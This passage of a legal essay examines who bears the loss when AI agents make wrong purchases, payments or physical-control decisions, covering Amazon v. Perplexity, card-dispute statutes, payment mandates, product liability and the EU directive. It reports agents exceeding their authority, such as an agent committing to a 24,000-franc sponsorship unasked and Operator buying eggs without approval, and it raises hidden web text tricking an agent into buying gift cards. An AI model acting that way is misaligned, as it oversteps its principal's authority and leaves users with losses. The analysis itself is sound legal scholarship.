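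The majority's test fits the guardrail and the human approver better than it fits the AI agent. An employee who writes a rule approving any purchase at 90% below list price is probably thinking of sellers' mistakes, and a court can ask her about it. If a human approver sees the $12 laptops and approves the purchase, the company knew of the mistake when it bought them, or at least should have known. The approval helps the company show it was careful, but the company may lose the bargain because of it.

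The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, offers legislators an alternative to examining the programmer's state of mind. It confirms that parties can form contracts through automated systems, and unless they agree otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional provision, the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. This would probably release a seller whose pricing agent had listed the laptops at $12. For the order of 400 cartridges, the outcome would depend on what the shop could tell about its customer. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

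### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known American case about a shopping agent, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns access to computers, and the ruling does not decide who pays for a bad purchase.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal anti-hacking law (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) and a similar California law.

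On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to last while the case continued, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The court reasoned that a customer may let the assistant into her account, but only Amazon can authorise access to Amazon's computers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

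On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. The statute punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges first had to establish who had accessed Amazon's. The law firm WSGR sets out the sequence that they relied on:

1. The browser on the customer's own machine requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's instructions.
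3. Perplexity's servers send back the next operation to perform on the page.
4. The assistant performs it in the customer's browser, which again contacts Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court held that the customer gains access with the assistant's help, so Amazon could not argue that Perplexity gained access through the assistant. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because "whoever" means a person and the judges considered the assistant a tool, however advanced.

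The court was also cautious because the statute carries criminal penalties, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's theory, customers might be prosecuted for helping an AI assistant access their own accounts. The California claim failed along with the federal one because the state law's definition of access, though broader, still depends on who causes the access.

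The ruling depends heavily on which machine requests the page. The court distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company whose own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Cooley and WSGR warn that a court could rule differently if the agent's provider contacts the shop directly, and Cooley adds that greater autonomy might also matter. Two shoppers could give the same instructions and receive the same wrong goods, one through an agent on her laptop and the other through an agent in a data centre. The hacking statute might treat the two providers differently, although the shoppers' losses are the same. The distinction makes some sense in a law against intrusion, but it would be a strange way to decide who pays for the goods.

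The case came closest to addressing bad purchases when Amazon tried to show that it would suffer harm without the injunction. Amazon argued the assistant might not pick the best price or product for the customer. According to Cooley, the court found this evidence weak and abstract.

The judges limited their holding, writing that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray give an earlier example of how much such terms can matter. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling under the hacking statute over its copying of public LinkedIn profiles, but it later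 lost on LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

Terms of service bind the people who accept them, including customers and possibly Perplexity. Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's post on his blog, asks in a comment on it where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not liable. A shopper who sends an agent into a store that forbids agents may be breaching her own contract with the store, even if nothing goes wrong with the purchase.

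Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's accusation that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what was on Perplexity's own servers. If the accusation concerns the route the data takes, it casts doubt on the fact that the August ruling relies on.

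That same weekend Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin says both moves relied on contract law rather than hacking law.

No court appears to have settled who bears the cost when an AI agent makes a wrong purchase. The Ninth Circuit wrote in August that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to ascribe responsibility for AI agents. For now, these disputes fall under payment rules that legislators wrote for stolen cards and cards lent to careless friends.

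### Disputing the charge

A shopper asks an agent to buy a coffee machine for under $200, and it buys one for $450. The shop delivers what the agent ordered. The shopper wants her bank to reverse the charge.

If she used a credit card, the federal Truth in Lending Act caps her liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder made the charge without actual, implied or apparent authority, and she received no benefit from it. If she paid by debit card or directly from her bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies. Under that Act, a transfer is unauthorised if someone else started it without actual authority and she received no benefit from it. She loses at most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning that it is missing, and up to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorised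 transfer within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, she can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

Debit protection looks broader in one respect, since apparent authority does not defeat it. But the statute excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official interpretation of the rules, a consumer who gives her card to a relative or colleague is fully liable for the transfers even if that person spends more than she allowed.

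An Alabama appeals court reached much the same result under the credit card rule in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Robert Martin lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, allowed him to charge up to $500. He had also asked American Express not to let the total go above $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that Martin had authorised the use by handing over the card voluntarily, so the $50 cap did not protect him.

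The shopper with the coffee machine is in Martin's position or a worse one. Under both statutes, a charge is unauthorised only if another *person* made it. If the agent is her tool, she bought the machine herself, so the charge does not qualify. If the other person is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company her card details. In either case she will probably have to pay, and if she keeps the machine she has also received a benefit.

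The customer is more likely to recover her money if a criminal is involved. If someone steals her login and uses the agent to shop, she can rely on the usual protection against theft. The case is harder to classify if hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into buying gift cards for the page's author. The author arranged the payment and benefited from it, but the agent sent it using access she had granted. Banks generally treat a payment as authorised when a fraudster persuades the customer to send it, and a bank could argue that the same applies when a fraudster tricks the customer's agent.

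If she paid by credit card, she can also dispute the charge as a *billing error* if the goods never arrived or were not what she agreed to buy. She must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The claim works if the shop sent a different machine, but not if it sent the $450 machine her agent ordered, because the goods match the agreement. Debit cards also have an error procedure, but it covers errors in the transfer, not disputes about the goods. Under that procedure, the bank must normally investigate within ten business days or provisionally return the money while it takes longer.

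The shopper's bank may send the charge back through the card network to the shop's bank, which is called a chargeback. The shop can contest it with evidence such as the order and proof of delivery. The shopper's bank has less information than the shopper or the shop. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that it may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky", which is a fair description when an agent has been manipulated. When an agent merely overspends, the older rules are fairly clear and favour the bank.

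The company in the payment example has even less protection, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most of its wire transfers. If the company and its bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss even if it never authorised the payment order. The company is even more likely to bear the loss when its own agent sent the order using the company's credentials.

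Article 4A also covers forged invoices that pair an approved supplier's name with a fraudster's account number. A bank that does not know of the mismatch can rely on the number alone. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if they don't match. If an agent receives the warning, the deployer needs a rule that stops the payment or passes it to the approver.

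### Signed mandates and the card networks

Much of the difficulty comes from missing evidence. A shopper may say she set a $200 limit while the agent's provider says she did not, and neither the shop nor the bank saw the instruction. A *payment mandate* is a record of the instruction, which the shopper signs electronically with a key on her device so that others can verify it later.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses several of these records. If the shopper is present, she signs a "cart mandate" that lists the exact items and the price, and the shop signs the cart too. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A separate "payment mandate" shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

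The card networks started by identifying the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives each registered agent a token that replaces the card number and that the network can link to the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests to a shop so that the shop can tell it from an ordinary bot. Perplexity declined to give Amazon that kind of identification. A shop that can recognise an agent can also refuse it, and neither system requires the shop to sell.

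A valid token shows that the payment came from a recognised agent, not that the agent bought the right thing. A mandate supplies evidence for the existing rules, but it doesn't amend the consumer statutes or decide by itself who pays. Under UETA, a signed mandate is a security procedure that helps to prove whose act an order was. If the buyer and shop have agreed to use it to catch errors, a party that skips the check may have to let the other cancel. Under the networks' general dispute rules, the shop usually bears an online fraud loss, but the loss usually shifts to the shopper's bank if the bank authenticated her. The shop also pays if it sent the wrong goods. Applied to the coffee machine, these rules probably lead to the following results.

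| What went wrong | What the signed record proves | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper signed a basket containing the wrong machine | She approved that machine at that price | The shopper, unless the shop accepts returns |
| The agent chose a poor machine for $180 while she was away | The purchase met her conditions | The shopper |
| The agent paid $450 under a signed maximum of $200 | The purchase broke her conditions | The shop, if it had the mandate and sold anyway; otherwise still the shopper, unless the agent's provider or the bank has promised to cover it |
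| A thief used her agent account | She did not sign, or a different device did | The shop or her bank, under the ordinary fraud rules |
| The shop sent a different machine | The shop had signed for the one she ordered | The shop |

A mandate makes the most difference in the case of the $450 machine. Without one, the shop can rely on an order that looked valid. If the order comes with a mandate stating the $200 maximum, the shop has notice of the limit, like a supplier who knows that a clerk may not spend that much. The shop can easily protect itself by having its software compare the price with the limit.

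Most instructions are not numerical, so somebody has to judge whether a purchase matches them. A shopper may sign a request for "a quiet coffee machine that fits under the cabinet", and the agent may buy a noisy one that doesn't fit. Her signed request lets everyone verify what she asked for, but not whether the machine meets it. The agent may also have drafted the mandate from a longer conversation and left out the condition that mattered. Her signature then counts against her, as it would on a paper contract she hadn't read.

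In November 2026, panellists at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, were still discussing how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated. PYMNTS reports that an enforcement attorney from New York wanted AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would put the loss on the firm best able to make the agent respect a $200 limit. The card and transfer statutes instead divide the loss between the consumer and her bank, so a consumer who wants the agent's provider to pay needs a promise in the provider's contract or a claim that its product was defective or its conduct careless.

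## Liability of those who supply the model and the guardrail

Someone harmed by an agent may want to sue the firms that built it, even without a contract with them. Product liability and negligence both allow this, but product liability mostly concerns physical harm, so misdirected payments are a poor example of it.

Suppose instead that a landlord buys an AI agent to run the hot water in an apartment building. The model proposes raising the tap water to 70°C to kill bacteria. The policy check supplied with the agent has no temperature limit, so it sends the request to the caretaker, who approves it on his phone. The water scalds a tenant. She could sue the landlord for carelessness, and may also have a claim against the application builder, the model's developer or the vendor of the policy engine.

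### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement of product liability distinguishes three kinds of defect. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies them to AI.

- A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, like one cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. The maker is liable "even though all possible care was exercised".
- It has a *design defect* if the maker produced it as planned but the plan was unsafe.
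- It has a *warning defect* if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

To prove a design defect under the Restatement, the tenant must show that a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Herbosch compares this test to the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 negligence case. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

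Suppose a 50°C limit costs the application builder $20 per building. Without it, one building in 10,000 has a scalding each year, and each scalding does $400,000 of harm. The expected harm is $40 per building per year (400,000 ÷ 10,000), so the limit pays for itself within six months. But the limit also stops the agent from heating water to 70°C to kill bacteria, and this loss of usefulness counts against it. A better alternative might allow 70°C only after the caretaker confirms that he has shut off the taps.

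Not all states use this test. Florida's supreme court declined in 2015 to require an alternative design and instead asks what an ordinary consumer would expect. In California, a claimant can rely on either consumer expectations or a comparison of risks and benefits. If she chooses the comparison and shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Consumer expectations are a vague standard for a new kind of software, but most people expect to be able to shower without being burned.

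Herbosch suggests that a developer may avoid liability for a risky agent by warning about the risk. A warning is a weaker defense if a safer design was reasonably available, because under the Restatement's official comments, warnings are not a substitute for a safer design. For example, a line in the manual about checking water temperatures would probably not excuse leaving out a $20 limit.

### When the missing part is a guardrail

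The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent was defective because it lacked adequate guardrails or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported the kind of incident that could lead to such a claim. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

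Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that whoever built or ran such an agent may be at fault if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Both safeguards are plausible alternative designs. A cap of 500 francs would have stopped the sponsorship, and a confirmation request would have waited until Heyneman woke up. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend, Yao would assign part of the fault to him.

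The argument is harder to make when the safeguard exists but fails. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that OpenAI had already added a safeguard meant to get the user's permission before purchases and other irreversible actions. The reporter would therefore have to describe a more reliable approval step, such as a payment tool that won't run without a code from his phone.

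Neither man could easily bring a product liability claim, because both lost only money. American product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. Herbosch notes that it consistently excludes purely economic loss, and that negligence law sometimes does too. So although a missing spending limit is easy to describe as a design defect, a claimant seeking compensation for the overspending will usually need a contract or a consumer protection statute. The tenant doesn't have this problem because she was physically injured.

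### Wrong outputs and wrong rules

A bad proposal from a model fits poorly into either main category of defect, manufacturing or design. The 70°C proposal resembles a manufacturing defect in that nobody intended it, but it did not come from a faulty copy, because every customer has the same model. The developer also knew that the model would sometimes be wrong. These two facts suggest a design defect, but a product can be reasonably safe without being perfect, and Herbosch stresses that an occasional error does not make an AI agent defective.

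He proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. If the product is the set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, the data resembles a raw material, and a maker can be liable for bad material however careful it was. He acknowledges that no established case law supports this. One difficulty is that a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and a developer that trains on flawed data has usually released the model it meant to. Even if a court accepted the analogy, the tenant would have to show that particular data led to her burn, and errors also have other causes.

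Causation is also a problem under the design test. If a reasonable alternative model would have made only 120 of the 200 wrong payment proposals a month, and no new ones, then 80 were avoidable, and the chance that any particular one was avoidable is 40%. American courts normally require a claimant to show that the defect more likely than not caused the harm. If the model's error rate is *p* and the alternative's is *q*, the chance is (*p* − *q*)/*p*, which exceeds one half only if *q* is less than half of *p*. A developer whose model makes two thirds more errors than the alternative could therefore win every individual case, unless the claimant has evidence about the particular error. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but Herbosch says they do so mainly in medical malpractice cases.

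Policy checks are easier to test. Rerunning the recorded request with and without a 50°C limit shows whether the limit would have protected the tenant, and it helps her expert work out what kind of fault it was:

| What the rerun shows | Likely claim |
|---|---|
| The rules prohibit 70°C, but the engine lets it through | A defect in the engine, close to a manufacturing defect if the engine departs from its specification |
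| The engine correctly applies a rule set that the builder supplied without a limit | A design defect in the builder's product |
| The engine correctly applies a limit that the landlord set too high | The landlord's own carelessness, unless the product made the mistake hard to avoid |
| The engine blocks the request in the test but had crashed on the day | A design defect if the engine lets requests through when it crashes and a safer default was reasonable |

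A rerun shows what the rule did, but it can't settle whether the rule was reasonable. The builder could still argue that buildings need to heat water to 70°C, or that nobody would expect a caretaker to approve it with the taps open. Either way, the argument would be about a specific rule and its effects.

### Is AI software a product?

All of this assumes that the agent is a product. American courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical objects, and Haykel reports that they typically classified standalone code and digital platforms as services. Herbosch expects them to accept AI agents as products, but he thinks the argument for classifying an agent as a service is strongest when the maker runs the system itself and charges for its output, as the makers of many AI agents do.

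The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company argued that its software was not a product and that the chatbots' words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

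In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not so far as they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the decision as extending an approach from litigation over social media addiction, in which a court looked at how particular features worked, not at whether a whole platform was a product.

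*Garcia* has limited authority. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed the mother's allegations were true. A trial court's decision also does not bind other courts. In July 2025 she refused permission for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning.

Later cases have not settled the question. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco court issued the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which brought together lawsuits against OpenAI from different counties, twelve in all according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The proceeding's title does not mean that the court has found ChatGPT to be a product. In April, a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but the dispute was about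 whether a parallel state case should stop it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Defendants still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google argued in May that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" do not suit product liability. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

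These cases concern what chatbots said to people. A defendant whose agent sets a boiler's temperature has a weaker free-speech argument, and the agent does what ordinary thermostats have done for decades. If courts separate a product's design from its expression, as the *Garcia* judge did, a missing temperature limit should count as a design issue.

### Who supplied the component?

An agent usually combines products from several firms. The maker of a finished product is responsible for its defects even if another firm supplied the defective component. The supplier of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating a sound component into a product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

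In *Garcia*, Google denied having supplied any proprietary part of Character.AI. The court agreed that Google would not be a component supplier just because Character.AI used technology similar to a Google model that was already public. But the mother alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and provided computing infrastructure without which the product could not exist. She blamed the model's human-like manner for her son's attachment to it. These allegations were enough for the claim against Google to continue.

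The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which Johnson Controls had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case held that designing the seats together was not, by itself, substantial participation in integrating them into the car. Most components are meant to work inside something else, so designing a part for that purpose cannot be enough.

Google's relationship with Character Technologies was also unusually close. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the technology started inside Google, and that Google later licensed it back and rehired key engineers. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers through a standard interface is much further from the finished product than Google was.

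In the hot-water case, the rule would probably work as follows:

A general-purpose model that sometimes suggests a bad temperature is probably not defective for that reason alone, particularly if its developer told agent builders to check its output. The tenant's case against the developer would be stronger if the developer knew that the model regularly failed to follow safety limits, or if its engineers had helped design the boiler agent and advised against a separate check.

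The application builder is the most natural defendant for the tenant to sue because it chose the model, connected it to the boiler and decided which guardrails to supply. It cannot defeat her claim by showing that someone else supplied the model.

*The guardrail vendor.* A policy engine that correctly applies other people's rules is like a sound valve in a badly designed boiler. The vendor is more exposed to liability if the engine misapplies a rule, if its consultants help write the rules, or if it ships an unsafe default. For example, Oathpost lets calls run by default when the engine crashes, and a claimant could argue that making the safer setting the default would cost the vendor almost nothing.

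The court in *Garcia* also let the mother pursue Google for aiding and abetting. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help, and the judge distinguished services tailored to one customer from those available to everyone on the same terms. A developer that learns a particular builder is selling a dangerous agent and continues to give it customised support could face the same claim.

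### The EU's revised directive

European law settles the product question by statute. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* dates the EU's rules to 1985 and their latest revision to 2024. The revised law, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to older ones.

The new directive defines software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that integrates such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

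A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The tenant doesn't have to prove carelessness or present an alternative design, although evidence that a cheap temperature limit was possible would still help her argue that the agent fell short. Courts must consider several circumstances, including a product's ability to keep learning and, if its very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose. The second matters especially to guardrail vendors, because a vendor that markets a policy engine as protection against dangerous actions may find it hard to describe the engine as a neutral tool.

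**Control after the sale.** A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defence if software, an update or the lack of a safety update caused the defect and was within its control. If the developer's update makes the agent propose higher temperatures, a manufacturer that controls the update cannot defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when the landlord bought it.

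**Substantial modification.** A firm that substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it makes the product more dangerous and alters its performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. A landlord who removes the policy check and connects the agent to an industrial boiler may have made a substantial change, but one who picks a temperature from the builder's menu probably has not.

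If the tenant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits for proportionality and trade secrets. She could ask for the model's proposal, the rule version and the record of the caretaker's approval. American litigants already have broad rights to such documents, but in many European countries these disclosure orders are a considerable change.

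**Presumptions.** The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court can presume the defect and the causal link in some situations. It presumes a defect if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely.

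The defendant can rebut each presumption, but the presumptions still help a claimant who can show only that a better model would have prevented 40% of the errors. If a court finds the original model defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the manufacturer has to show that the harm had another cause.

If more than one firm is liable for the same damage, the tenant can claim the full amount from any of them, and the firms then settle their shares among themselves. The caretaker's approval does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the tenant. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. A vendor whose engine correctly applied the builder's rule set would probably rely on this defence.

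Manufacturers can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence will be hard to use for ordinary model errors, because developers know about them and often warn users.

### Who can claim in Europe, and for what

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. If an agent wipes a family's photo archive, the family can claim for the resulting losses, but a company whose agent wipes its customer database cannot.

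The company that loses $100,000 a month to wrong payments also cannot claim under the directive. It is not a natural person, and its loss is neither an injury nor damage to property or private data. A self-employed supplier who never receives her money is a natural person, but she cannot claim either because her loss is purely financial. Both would have to rely on a contract or national fault-based liability, however obvious the defect in the policy engine was.

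The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A business that sues an AI supplier in Europe for carelessness therefore faces ordinary national rules on proof.

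Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025, which left parliament a year to pass it. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The tenant's rights may therefore depend temporarily on which country the building is in.

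### Judging features instead of outputs

Neither a product defect nor a breach of the duty of care is easy to establish from a single bad output. Yao proposes judging what the developer built around the model. Under this "Reasonable Agent Standard", an agent needs four things:

1. Before a high-risk action, it describes the action and gets confirmation. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, or have significant financial or legal consequences.
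2. When it gives advice that someone may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During long tasks, it periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. The firm that controls the logging keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, tool calls, permissions and approvals.

A court can verify much of this from the code, the interface and the logs without deciding how often a language model should be right. If the logs are missing or selective, Yao would let the court draw conclusions against the firm that controlled them. This inference matters because the firm most likely to face a claim often holds the best evidence.

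A developer can satisfy such a list without making the agent safe. In the hot-water case, the agent had the confirmation feature and the caretaker approved the action it described, but the tenant was still burned. A temperature limit would have protected her better. Yao discusses caps and other restrictions, and acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests. But a standard that is easy to audit encourages firms to add whatever the auditor looks for, and another confirmation request is usually cheaper to add than a safeguard against a wrong answer.

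Yao also argues that a developer should face strict product liability for a design defect if its agent abandons the user's goal altogether. American law may not go that far. Herbosch points out that under the 1998 Restatement, the test for a design defect depends mostly on what was reasonable, and truly strict liability is largely confined to manufacturing defects.

Herbosch's own account relies more on ordinary negligence. A developer should build software that is reliable for its intended use and tell deployers about its limits. It does not have to keep improving the model once the cost exceeds the benefit. A deployer should choose a suitable agent and supervise it, and this duty grows as the deployer learns more about the risks. If the builder told the landlord that the agent sometimes proposes scalding temperatures, the landlord has less excuse for relying on it blindly.

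He rejects the argument that unpredictable software makes harm unforeseeable. The law requires a defendant to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Anyone who lets software control hot water can foresee a scalding, even without predicting the 70°C proposal. This is a good answer to developers who might use foreseeability to revive the defence that California has abolished.

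But that answer applies equally to everyone, because the developer, the builder, the vendor and the landlord could all foresee that an AI agent might set the water too hot. Yao accepts that foreseeability at this level can establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how a court should allocate fault among them. Herbosch's emphasis on information helps only partly, because a developer can send every customer a long list of possible errors, and the landlord may learn very little from it about which one to guard against.

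Herbosch thinks existing law is too lenient on developers. He would generally make them strictly liable, with exceptions where a deployer made an informed choice to accept the risk or where the technology brings large benefits to society that its maker cannot charge for. American courts are unlikely to adopt such a rule on their own, so legislation would probably be needed.

### Bills in Congress

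Two proposals in the US Congress would move in that direction. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would cover some losses that product liability now excludes.

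The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could help the tenant hold the model's developer liable without proving that the model was defective, but the landlord who bought the agent may not count as a third party. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment.

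## When the policy check fails or is missing

A claimant who cannot show that a guardrail was a defective product may still be able to show that somebody ran it carelessly. The deployer usually decides which rules are in force, so most of these claims will be against deployers. The careless party could also be a consultant who wrote the rules or a service company that operated them.

### What the claimant has to prove

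The company in the payment example mostly loses its own money. Its carelessness matters when it tries to recover that money from somebody else, such as the application builder, who will reply that the company should have had better rules. If the company pays clients' invoices from the clients' own accounts, the clients can sue it directly. A contract will usually govern much of that dispute, and American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss.

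A claimant who argues that the rules were inadequate has to name a precaution that the company left out, and show that a reasonable company would have taken it and that it would have prevented the loss. For the forged invoice, the obvious candidate is a rule that checks the account number against the company's supplier records.

An expert can rerun the recorded request under the rules in force that day and again under the proposed rules. If the first run allows the payment and the second blocks it, the claimant has most of the proof of causation. The version history can also show who wrote the rule, when it took effect and who last changed it. Suppose an employee wrote the rule in March, two forged invoices got past it in May, and nobody had changed it when a third arrived in July. The company can hardly argue that the third forgery was unforeseeable. A model's mistake is much harder to trace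 to one person's decision on a particular date.

This depends on good records. Tripathi and colleagues want the software that runs an agent to be able to show who started each action, which policy allowed it and what approval it needed. They would also freeze the security settings under which a reviewer approved a service, which would make any later loosening of the rules easy to spot. If the company has overwritten its supplier list since the payment, the expert has to reconstruct what the check compared.

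Hindsight is a bigger problem, because somebody can write a rule that would have stopped any known loss. The claimant has to show that a reasonable company would have had the rule before the loss, so the expert should also run the rule on the month's correct payments and count how many it would have held up.

### The cost of a tighter rule

The Hand formula weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm. In the payment example, suppose a tighter rule costs the company $30,000 a month and blocks 90% of the wrong payments instead of 80%. If the approver still stops half of the rest, the monthly loss falls from $100,000 to $50,000. The company would spend $30,000 to avoid $50,000 in losses, so leaving the rule out looks careless.

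The cost of an extra precaution is compared with the harm it would avoid, not with the whole loss. Raising the rate again from 90% to 95% would prevent five more wrong payments, worth $25,000 in total. If the increase cost another $30,000 a month, the company could reasonably decline to make it.

The result also depends on costs and habits that are easy to overlook:

- If the tighter rule wrongly stops 1% of the 9,800 correct payments, and each delay costs $250, the false alarms add $24,500. The rule then costs $54,500 and saves $50,000.
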